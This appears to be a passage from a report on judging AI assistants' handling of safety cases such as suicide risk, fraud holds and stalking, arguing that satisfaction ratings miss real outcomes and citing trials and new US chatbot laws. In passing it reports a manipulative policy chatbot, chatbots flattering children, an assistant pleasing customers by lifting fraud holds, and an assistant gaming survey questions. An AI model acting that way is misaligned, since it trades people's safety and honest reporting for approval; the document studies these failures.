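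Of the people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The control group talked about hobbies and also received advice, which 59.5% said they had followed. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. But the people who discussed a problem ended up with no better well-being than the control group, and right after the chat their well-being was slightly worse.

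After the chat, participants rated how safe and how valuable the advice was. These ratings did not predict who followed the advice once the researchers accounted for whether people intended to follow it. At follow-up, people who had followed the advice rated how much better it had made them feel about one point out of five higher than those who hadn't. That gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. If the researchers had surveyed only the people who discussed a problem, they might have credited the advice with a benefit that a chat about hobbies also produced.

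We can't conclude much about safety cases from the trial. The researchers avoided crises for ethical reasons, used an extra filter to remove harmful advice and relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. In each group, 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably more depressed or anxious. These rates are similar, but if the nine groups were about the same size, the control group had only about 250 people, so the trial would probably miss any difference smaller than about five percentage points.

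Longer trials have also found that a pleasant chatbot doesn't necessarily do people any lasting good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people used different versions of a chatbot for a month. The version designed to build a relationship with them lifted their mood at first, but the effect faded, and their emotional and social health was no better at the end. A company that asked how people felt after their first few chats would have picked that version. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Both trials measured outcomes that a satisfaction survey leaves out, though neither was about people in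 immediate danger.

Outside a paid trial, people are much harder to find again. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) took part, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted the results using a statistical model of who was likely to return. That is better than ignoring the problem, but it depends on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can check.

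A trial can also measure what people decide to do, without waiting for real harm. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and whether to see a GP or go to hospital. One group used a chatbot, and the other used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

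The chatbot users did not make better decisions, even though the same models had done well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Users often didn't know which details to give, and the advice they got mixed good with bad. Reviewers who saw only the chatbot's answers to well-written questions would have missed these problems. The scenarios were invented, and someone with a real headache might ask more questions because their own health is at stake. Newer models may also be better at getting the necessary details from users.

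No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people in a crisis, or customers in the middle of a fraud, to different general-purpose assistants and then checked whether they were safe. Until someone runs one, claims that an assistant protects them rest on expert review and on outcomes without a fair comparison.

### Consent and privacy

Follow-up requires the company to keep contact details and link them to very private information. Crisis lines have traditionally let people stay anonymous, and Hoffberg and colleagues point out that this conflicts with following up with callers.

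Asking for personal information too early can drive people away. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian suicide prevention website that asked for it before connecting visitors to help, and many left at that point. An assistant should therefore help first and ask about follow-up later.

Some services don't ask each person for consent. A Canadian crisis line's terms of service allowed it to share records with researchers once it had removed identifying details and an ethics board had approved the study, according to *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel*. The veterans in the letters study didn't give consent either, because the evaluation didn't count as research under the veterans' health system's rules. They could opt out of the letters, and only 70 did.

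An opt-out keeps far more people in the sample than an opt-in, which makes the results more reliable. It is easier to defend when researchers only count events in existing records than when they phone people about a crisis. Few customers read terms of service, so a low opt-out rate doesn't prove that people understood what they could opt out of. A company should say in plain words, at the end of the chat, what it will check and for how long.

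In a randomized trial, every version has to meet the standard for adequate handling. A company may compare two ways of offering a helpline number, but it can't withhold the number from half of the people to see what happens.

### When a message is dangerous

A message asking "Did our advice about your stalker help?" could be worse than no follow-up for the woman whose former partner got into her email. He could read it and reply in her name that everything is fine, and the company would record a good outcome.

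The safest time to arrange follow-up is during the original conversation, once the assistant or a specialist has reason to believe they are talking to the right person. They can ask whether a later message would be safe, which number or address to use, and what time of day to send it. Someone who lives with an abuser may prefer to make contact herself. If she hasn't agreed to a safe method, the company shouldn't write to her.

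Any message should look ordinary, with a neutral sender and no mention of the case, even in the preview on a locked phone. A caller needs to check who has answered before saying why they are ringing. These precautions will lower the response rate, and the company should accept that. It can still check the account for new attempts to get in, which puts nobody at risk.

### When follow-up finds someone in danger

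A company that asks people whether they are safe has to be ready for some to say no. If it reads the replies only once a month, it may learn about an emergency weeks too late.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) shows how much work a proper response takes. The researchers, from a digital-therapeutics company, tested a mental health chatbot called Sona with people recruited online. Whenever a questionnaire answer suggested suicidal thoughts, a clinician tried to phone the user. In a second round, clinicians also tried to phone users who made worrying remarks in the chat.

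The clinicians first tried to contact flagged users after about 11 minutes on average, but they reached only 25 of 81 in the first round. In the second round, after adding text messages, they reached 73 of 172. Most of the users they couldn't reach kept chatting with Sona, but the researchers rightly say this doesn't show that those users were safe. Clinicians were on duty day and night from Monday to Friday in the second round, but eight of the 50 alerts that came from chats arrived at the weekend.

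Seven of the flagged users later gave interviews. They appreciated the call, but it surprised several of them, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might call. One user suggested a separate page at sign-up that clearly states that a clinician might call.

Helping someone in danger doesn't usually mean sending the police. In a study of 491 Lifeline callers at imminent risk, about three quarters worked with the counsellor to keep themselves safe. A company still needs to decide in advance who will call the emergency services for people who don't cooperate, and what staff should do if they don't know where the person is.

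Stepping in also changes the outcome the company is trying to measure. The Beijing counsellors offered help, including a safety plan, whenever a follow-up call revealed high risk, so some callers may be alive because of the study. In a trial, both groups should get the same help, which keeps the comparison fair but may shrink the difference between the versions.

Following up is still worthwhile, as the case of one Sona user shows. The first questionnaire triggered an alert, but the user didn't respond to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another. This time the user answered a text and told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, and police went to check on the user, who denied intending suicide and stayed at home. The crisis service then took over the follow-up.

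## What satisfaction can still tell, and how to combine the measures

The best argument for caring about satisfaction in safety cases is that a service can only help people who keep talking to it, and someone who feels dismissed may end the conversation, say less next time or never come back.

### What unhappy people may know

Before the helpline trial in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, the researchers asked people who had taken an online test for suicidal thoughts why they didn't want to talk to a counsellor. Of the 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts who gave usable answers, 259 said talking wouldn't work, which was the most common reason. Some said professional help had already failed them, or that the counsellor wouldn't believe them. Only about a fifth of the people who took the test answered the question, so nobody knows how many had been put off by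 a bad experience. But a dismissive chatbot could easily give someone another reason not to ask for help.

A chatbot may also be the only place someone mentions the danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. In SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who surveyed more than 2,000 American middle schoolers, says children use chatbots for reasons they wouldn't share with parents and teachers. If people like these find the chatbot cold, they may tell nobody. But the woman in NPR's story died even though she evidently found ChatGPT easy to confide in.

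Even accurate advice can stop people from talking. One practitioner whom Cha and colleagues interviewed thought that telling a child that school staff have to report abuse would probably scare the child out of seeking help. A reviewer who checked that reply for accuracy would pass it. But the practitioner was guessing how a child would react, and the best way to check is to ask young people.

Complaints can also reveal failures that reviewers miss. For example, a customer can report that the fraud team never made the call the assistant promised, which the transcript wouldn't show. A complaint may be the only way the company hears from someone outside the conversation, such as the woman whose stalker got the recovery code. The company should read every complaint about a safety case, even if there are only five a year. It shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as good news, because many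 of the people missing from the ratings don't complain either.

### When the expert response does harm

Experts can be wrong about what a person needs. In the United States, people often call 911 about mental health crises that don't need urgent medical care. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research showing that police often respond to these calls, and that the encounters can end in arrests, injuries or shootings.

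KFF Health News reports that people sent to psychiatric hospitals against their will are more likely to attempt suicide afterwards than those who chose to go. Confounding by indication could explain this, since doctors are more likely to force treatment on people in greater danger. It also reports that forced treatment can make young people less likely to disclose suicidal feelings later. If so, an intervention that keeps someone safe at the time could make them harder to help later.

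People who have been through such interventions have had little say in the rules. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had lived through mental health crises, and argues that research and hotline policy often leave out their views. Trans Lifeline campaigns on this issue and its respondents were not a random sample, so the study can't show how often an intervention does harm, but it can identify kinds of harm that a crisis line's own records might miss.

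Experts also disagree about when to call the police. The US crisis line, 988 Lifeline (2024), expects its counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or already happening and they can't agree a less invasive plan with the person. Most of the therapists interviewed for *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can*, a study of queer therapists' views of the police, preferred not to rely on 911. One had never told a client to call it, and recommended a mobile crisis team or an emergency room instead.

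Suppose a company's reviewers check only whether the assistant got emergency help. They would pass a conversation that led to a police visit, even if the person was injured during the visit or decided because of it never to mention suicide again. The company would have to ask the person to learn about either harm.

### Does autonomy make approval the verdict?

These cases suggest a broader objection. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, so a reviewer who fails a conversation the customer was happy with may simply be overruling the customer. On this view, the customer's approval should settle whether the assistant did well.

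The objection is partly right. A woman who has lived with a violent man probably knows better than a support desk whether reporting him to the police would make him more dangerous. If she understands her options and decides not to report him, an assistant that keeps pressing her is handling the case badly. The review criteria should therefore include whether the assistant explained the options and accepted an informed refusal.

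But this doesn't mean her rating, or anyone else's, should settle whether the assistant handled the case well. The man with £40,000 wants to invest his savings, but the scammer has no investment to sell him. If the assistant lifts the hold, it does what he asked but helps the scammer take the money he wanted to invest. His five-star rating would reflect his belief that he was sending the money to an investment adviser. The stalker knows what he is choosing, but he has no right to make choices about his former partner's email.

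Average ratings have even less to do with autonomy. If a woman agrees to a police visit, her agreement matters because the police are coming to her home, and the approval of 800 other customers can't replace it.

The hardest cases involve an adult in immediate danger who understands the help on offer and refuses it. Asking the person afterwards provides useful evidence, but it isn't enough to determine whether the company should have intervened. Some people may be grateful for an intervention they hated at the time, others may still resent it years later, and those who died can't answer. The company should record what the person wanted as well as what it did and what happened, so that reviewers can see when it overrode someone's wishes, even if the outcome was good.

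Autonomy therefore gives people a strong claim to be asked what happened to them and what they wanted, but their satisfaction doesn't measure whether they were safe.

### How to test whether ratings can stand in for outcomes

A company might still hope that ratings follow outcomes closely enough that it doesn't need to measure outcomes. Medical researchers have the same hope when they use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, because waiting for strokes would take years.

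Some surrogates have failed badly. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of these drugs, and found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. Over an average follow-up of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of those two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

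In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which a company could apply to a new version of its assistant:

1. The new version changes ratings.
2. The new version changes protective outcomes.
3. Ratings predict protective outcomes.
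4. Among customers who gave the same rating, outcomes don't depend on which version they used.

A correlation between ratings and outcomes meets only the third condition. The invented figures below show why that isn't enough. Suppose 20,000 customers ask a bank to lift a hold. The bank randomly assigns each customer to an old or a new version of its assistant, and later checks who lost money to a scammer.

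| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Satisfied customers who lost money | 300 (5%) | 640 (8%) |
| Dissatisfied customers | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Dissatisfied customers who lost money | 400 (10%) | 260 (13%) |
| All customers who lost money | 700 (7%) | 900 (9%) |

With both versions, satisfied customers were less likely to lose money, so ratings and outcomes are correlated. The new version also satisfied more people. Using the old version's loss rates, the bank would have expected 5% of the 8,000 satisfied customers and 10% of the 2,000 dissatisfied ones to lose money, or 600 people. In fact 900 did, perhaps because the new version pleased people by lifting more holds.

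The figures don't meet the fourth condition, because satisfied customers lost money more often with the new version (8%) than with the old one (5%). This condition is hard to prove, because a small study may miss a real difference. Customers who are satisfied with the new version may also differ from those who were satisfied with the old one, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

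Statisticians have therefore also compared results across many trials, to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A bank could do this with, say, 20 past changes to its assistant that it tested by random assignment. For each change, it would compare the effect on the average rating with the effect on fraud losses. If the changes that raised ratings most also cut losses most, ratings would be a reasonable guide to how the next change of the same kind would affect losses. They might still mislead the bank about a different kind of change, such as training the assistant on the ratings.

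Few companies will have 20 such tests with known outcomes. They can start by comparing ratings with expert reviews, as long as the reviewers haven't seen the ratings.

They should do this separately for each type of case. Suppose an assistant fails 2% of stolen-card cases, which get 4.7 stars on average, and 15% of payment holds, which get 3.9. In the combined data, low ratings will seem to predict failures. But customers may rate well-handled and badly handled holds the same, in which case the bank learns from the ratings only that holds are harder than stolen cards.

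### Questions people can answer

Instead of asking people how satisfied they were, a company can ask them about things they are in a good position to know.

| Question | What the answer can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant ask whether you were safe? | Whether the person noticed the question | Whether the assistant responded well to the answer |
| Did you know what to do next? | Whether the advice was clear to them | Whether the advice was right |
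| Did the person we said would ring you get in touch? | Whether the handover happened | Whether the call helped |
| Was there anything you wanted to tell us but didn't? | Whether they held something back | What would have happened if they had said it |
| Did we do anything you didn't want? | Whether the company overrode their wishes | Whether it was right to |

The best evidence for this approach comes from patient surveys that ask about specific experiences. *Should Health Care Providers Be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?*, by researchers who helped develop the main US surveys of this kind, reports no published evidence that doctors raised their scores by giving inappropriate care. The researchers intend the surveys to be used alongside measures of technical quality, and don't use them to judge whether a treatment was right.

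RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014), a short version by two of the same researchers, adds that specific answers can show a provider what to change. If a bank learns that 40% of customers with a payment hold didn't know what to do next, it can rewrite its explanation of the hold. An average rating of 3.9 stars would give the bank much less information about what to change.

Specific questions have also been useful in studies of chatbots and crisis lines. People in the Google DeepMind experiments noticed that the more manipulative of the policy chatbots was less balanced. Beijing hotline callers' ratings of their own distress helped predict later suicide attempts.

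None of these studies tested the questions in the table on people who had just talked to an AI assistant during a crisis, and a frightened person may remember little of what the assistant wrote. But a company can check answers to the first question against its transcripts. If most people whom the assistant asked about their safety say it did, and most of the others say it didn't, the answers are reliable enough to use.

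Wrong answers can also be informative. If people don't remember that the assistant asked about safety in its sixth paragraph, they probably didn't read that far. Some practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study thought the chatbots' replies were too long for children, who might stop after the first paragraph. A reviewer who reads every word could easily miss this problem.

Experience questions are still subject to non-response bias, and companies can game them. For example, an assistant would score very well on the first question if it asked every customer with a parcel query whether they were safe.

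### Choosing between two assistants

Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants. It has randomly assigned customers to them, and reviewers who don't know which assistant is which have read 400 randomly chosen safety cases from each.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Safety cases reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Cases handled inadequately | 24 (6%) | 8 (2%) |

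The difference in failure rates is 4 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, the company can calculate the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance would shift the difference:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 400) ≈ 0.014

The plausible range is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.3 to 6.7 points. In 10,000 safety cases, B would mishandle about 400 fewer than A, with a plausible range of 130 to 670.

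If the company averaged the two measures into one score, a slightly more pleasant chat could make up for a suicidal student whom the assistant ignored. A's rating is 92% of the maximum and it handles 94% of safety cases adequately, for an average of 93%. B gets 86% and 98%, for an average of 92%. A would score higher even though B handles more safety cases adequately.

A better rule is to set a maximum failure rate for each type of safety case, then use ratings and experience questions to choose among the assistants that meet it. If the limit is 3%, B passes and A doesn't. The company should also check how serious the failures were. If A's 24 failures were all slightly unclear wording, and B told eight people to keep charging a swollen battery, the company would choose the wrong assistant by counting failures alone.

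If the failures are about equally serious, the company should use B for safety cases now and start following up outcomes. It could keep A for parcels, but some conversations become safety cases halfway through, as the student's did, so it would need a reliable way to switch those to B. It should also find out why B gets lower ratings. If customers accept the holds but can't understand the explanations, clearer explanations could make B safer and better liked.

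Follow-up would show whether the failures reviewers found lead to harm. Suppose that 30% of mishandled cases end in harm, compared with 2% of the others. Then 3.7% of A's cases and 2.6% of B's would end in harm. In the 400 cases reviewers read for each assistant, that is about 15 people for A and 10 for B, and chance alone would typically shift the difference by five. The company would need to trace about 3,800 cases per assistant to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

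If it traced 4,000 for each, it might get one of these results:

| People harmed with A | People harmed with B | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 102 | B's better handling prevents harm | Keep using B |
| 120 | 120 | A's failures seldom matter, or B does harm that reviewers can't see | Find out which before relying on ratings to choose |
| 100 | 145 | B meets the criteria but puts people off, or the criteria are wrong | Switch to A and rewrite the criteria |

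In the first and third rows, the difference of 45 people is about three times what chance would typically produce. The third row would support the case for measuring satisfaction. B asks every required question, but so coldly that people close the chat and send the money from another bank, or never ring the helpline. B's lower ratings would have been an early warning of this, and follow-up would have confirmed it.

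### What laws and companies count

Several US states now require companies to publish figures about dangerous conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers *companion chatbots*, defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data, and its health department, CDPH, plans to use them to recommend further policies.

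The law requires companies to report counts of actions, but not satisfaction scores or whether anyone rang the helpline or was safer afterwards. The annual report may include only the items the law lists, so a company that knew its users' outcomes would have to publish them elsewhere.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many people needed one. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 50,000, the second may have more users, a better detector, or a habit of sending the helpline number to anyone who mentions a bad day. The count also leaves out people who needed a referral and didn't get one. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help.

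Oregon and Washington will require the same count under laws that take effect in January 2027 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Oregon also requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot should do if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a referral. By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*).

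These reporting rules don't cover most customer-service assistants. California exempts bots used only for customer service, and Oregon's similar exemption also covers financial services. Washington exempts customer-service bots unless they sustain a relationship with the user and are likely to provoke an emotional response. So the bank with the payment hold, the email provider and the shop that sold the power bank would probably not have to report anything. The provider of the student's chatbot might have to, because Gluck thinks California's and Washington's definitions could cover general-purpose assistants.

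California's newer law goes further for children. Adam's Law takes its name from Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes several measures that relate to the problems with satisfaction scores:

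- Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, or from discouraging them from telling a suitable adult about a danger.
- They must provide a way for people outside the conversation to report incidents.
- They must test with children and parents whether the safety features are easy to find and use.
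- Independent auditors must check whether companies follow the law, with the first audits due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

The law also makes an exception for cases where the standard expert response could do harm. When a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It shouldn't notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

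Only one part of the law deals with outcomes. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable and keep the records for at least three years. It doesn't have to look for such cases or publish how many it knows about. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. Earlier drafts, tracked by CalMatters (2026), would have required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, but the final law dropped this requirement.

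Companies' own figures have similar gaps. Intercom publishes resolution rates and estimates of customer satisfaction. OpenAI has published how often its models meet its standards in conversations about suicide, which measures handling. Neither set shows what happened to people afterwards.

A more useful public report would give the number of safety cases the company detected, the share in which it offered help, and the failure rate in a random sample reviewed by outside experts. For payment holds, a bank could also report how many customers lost money within 90 days, because it already has the records.
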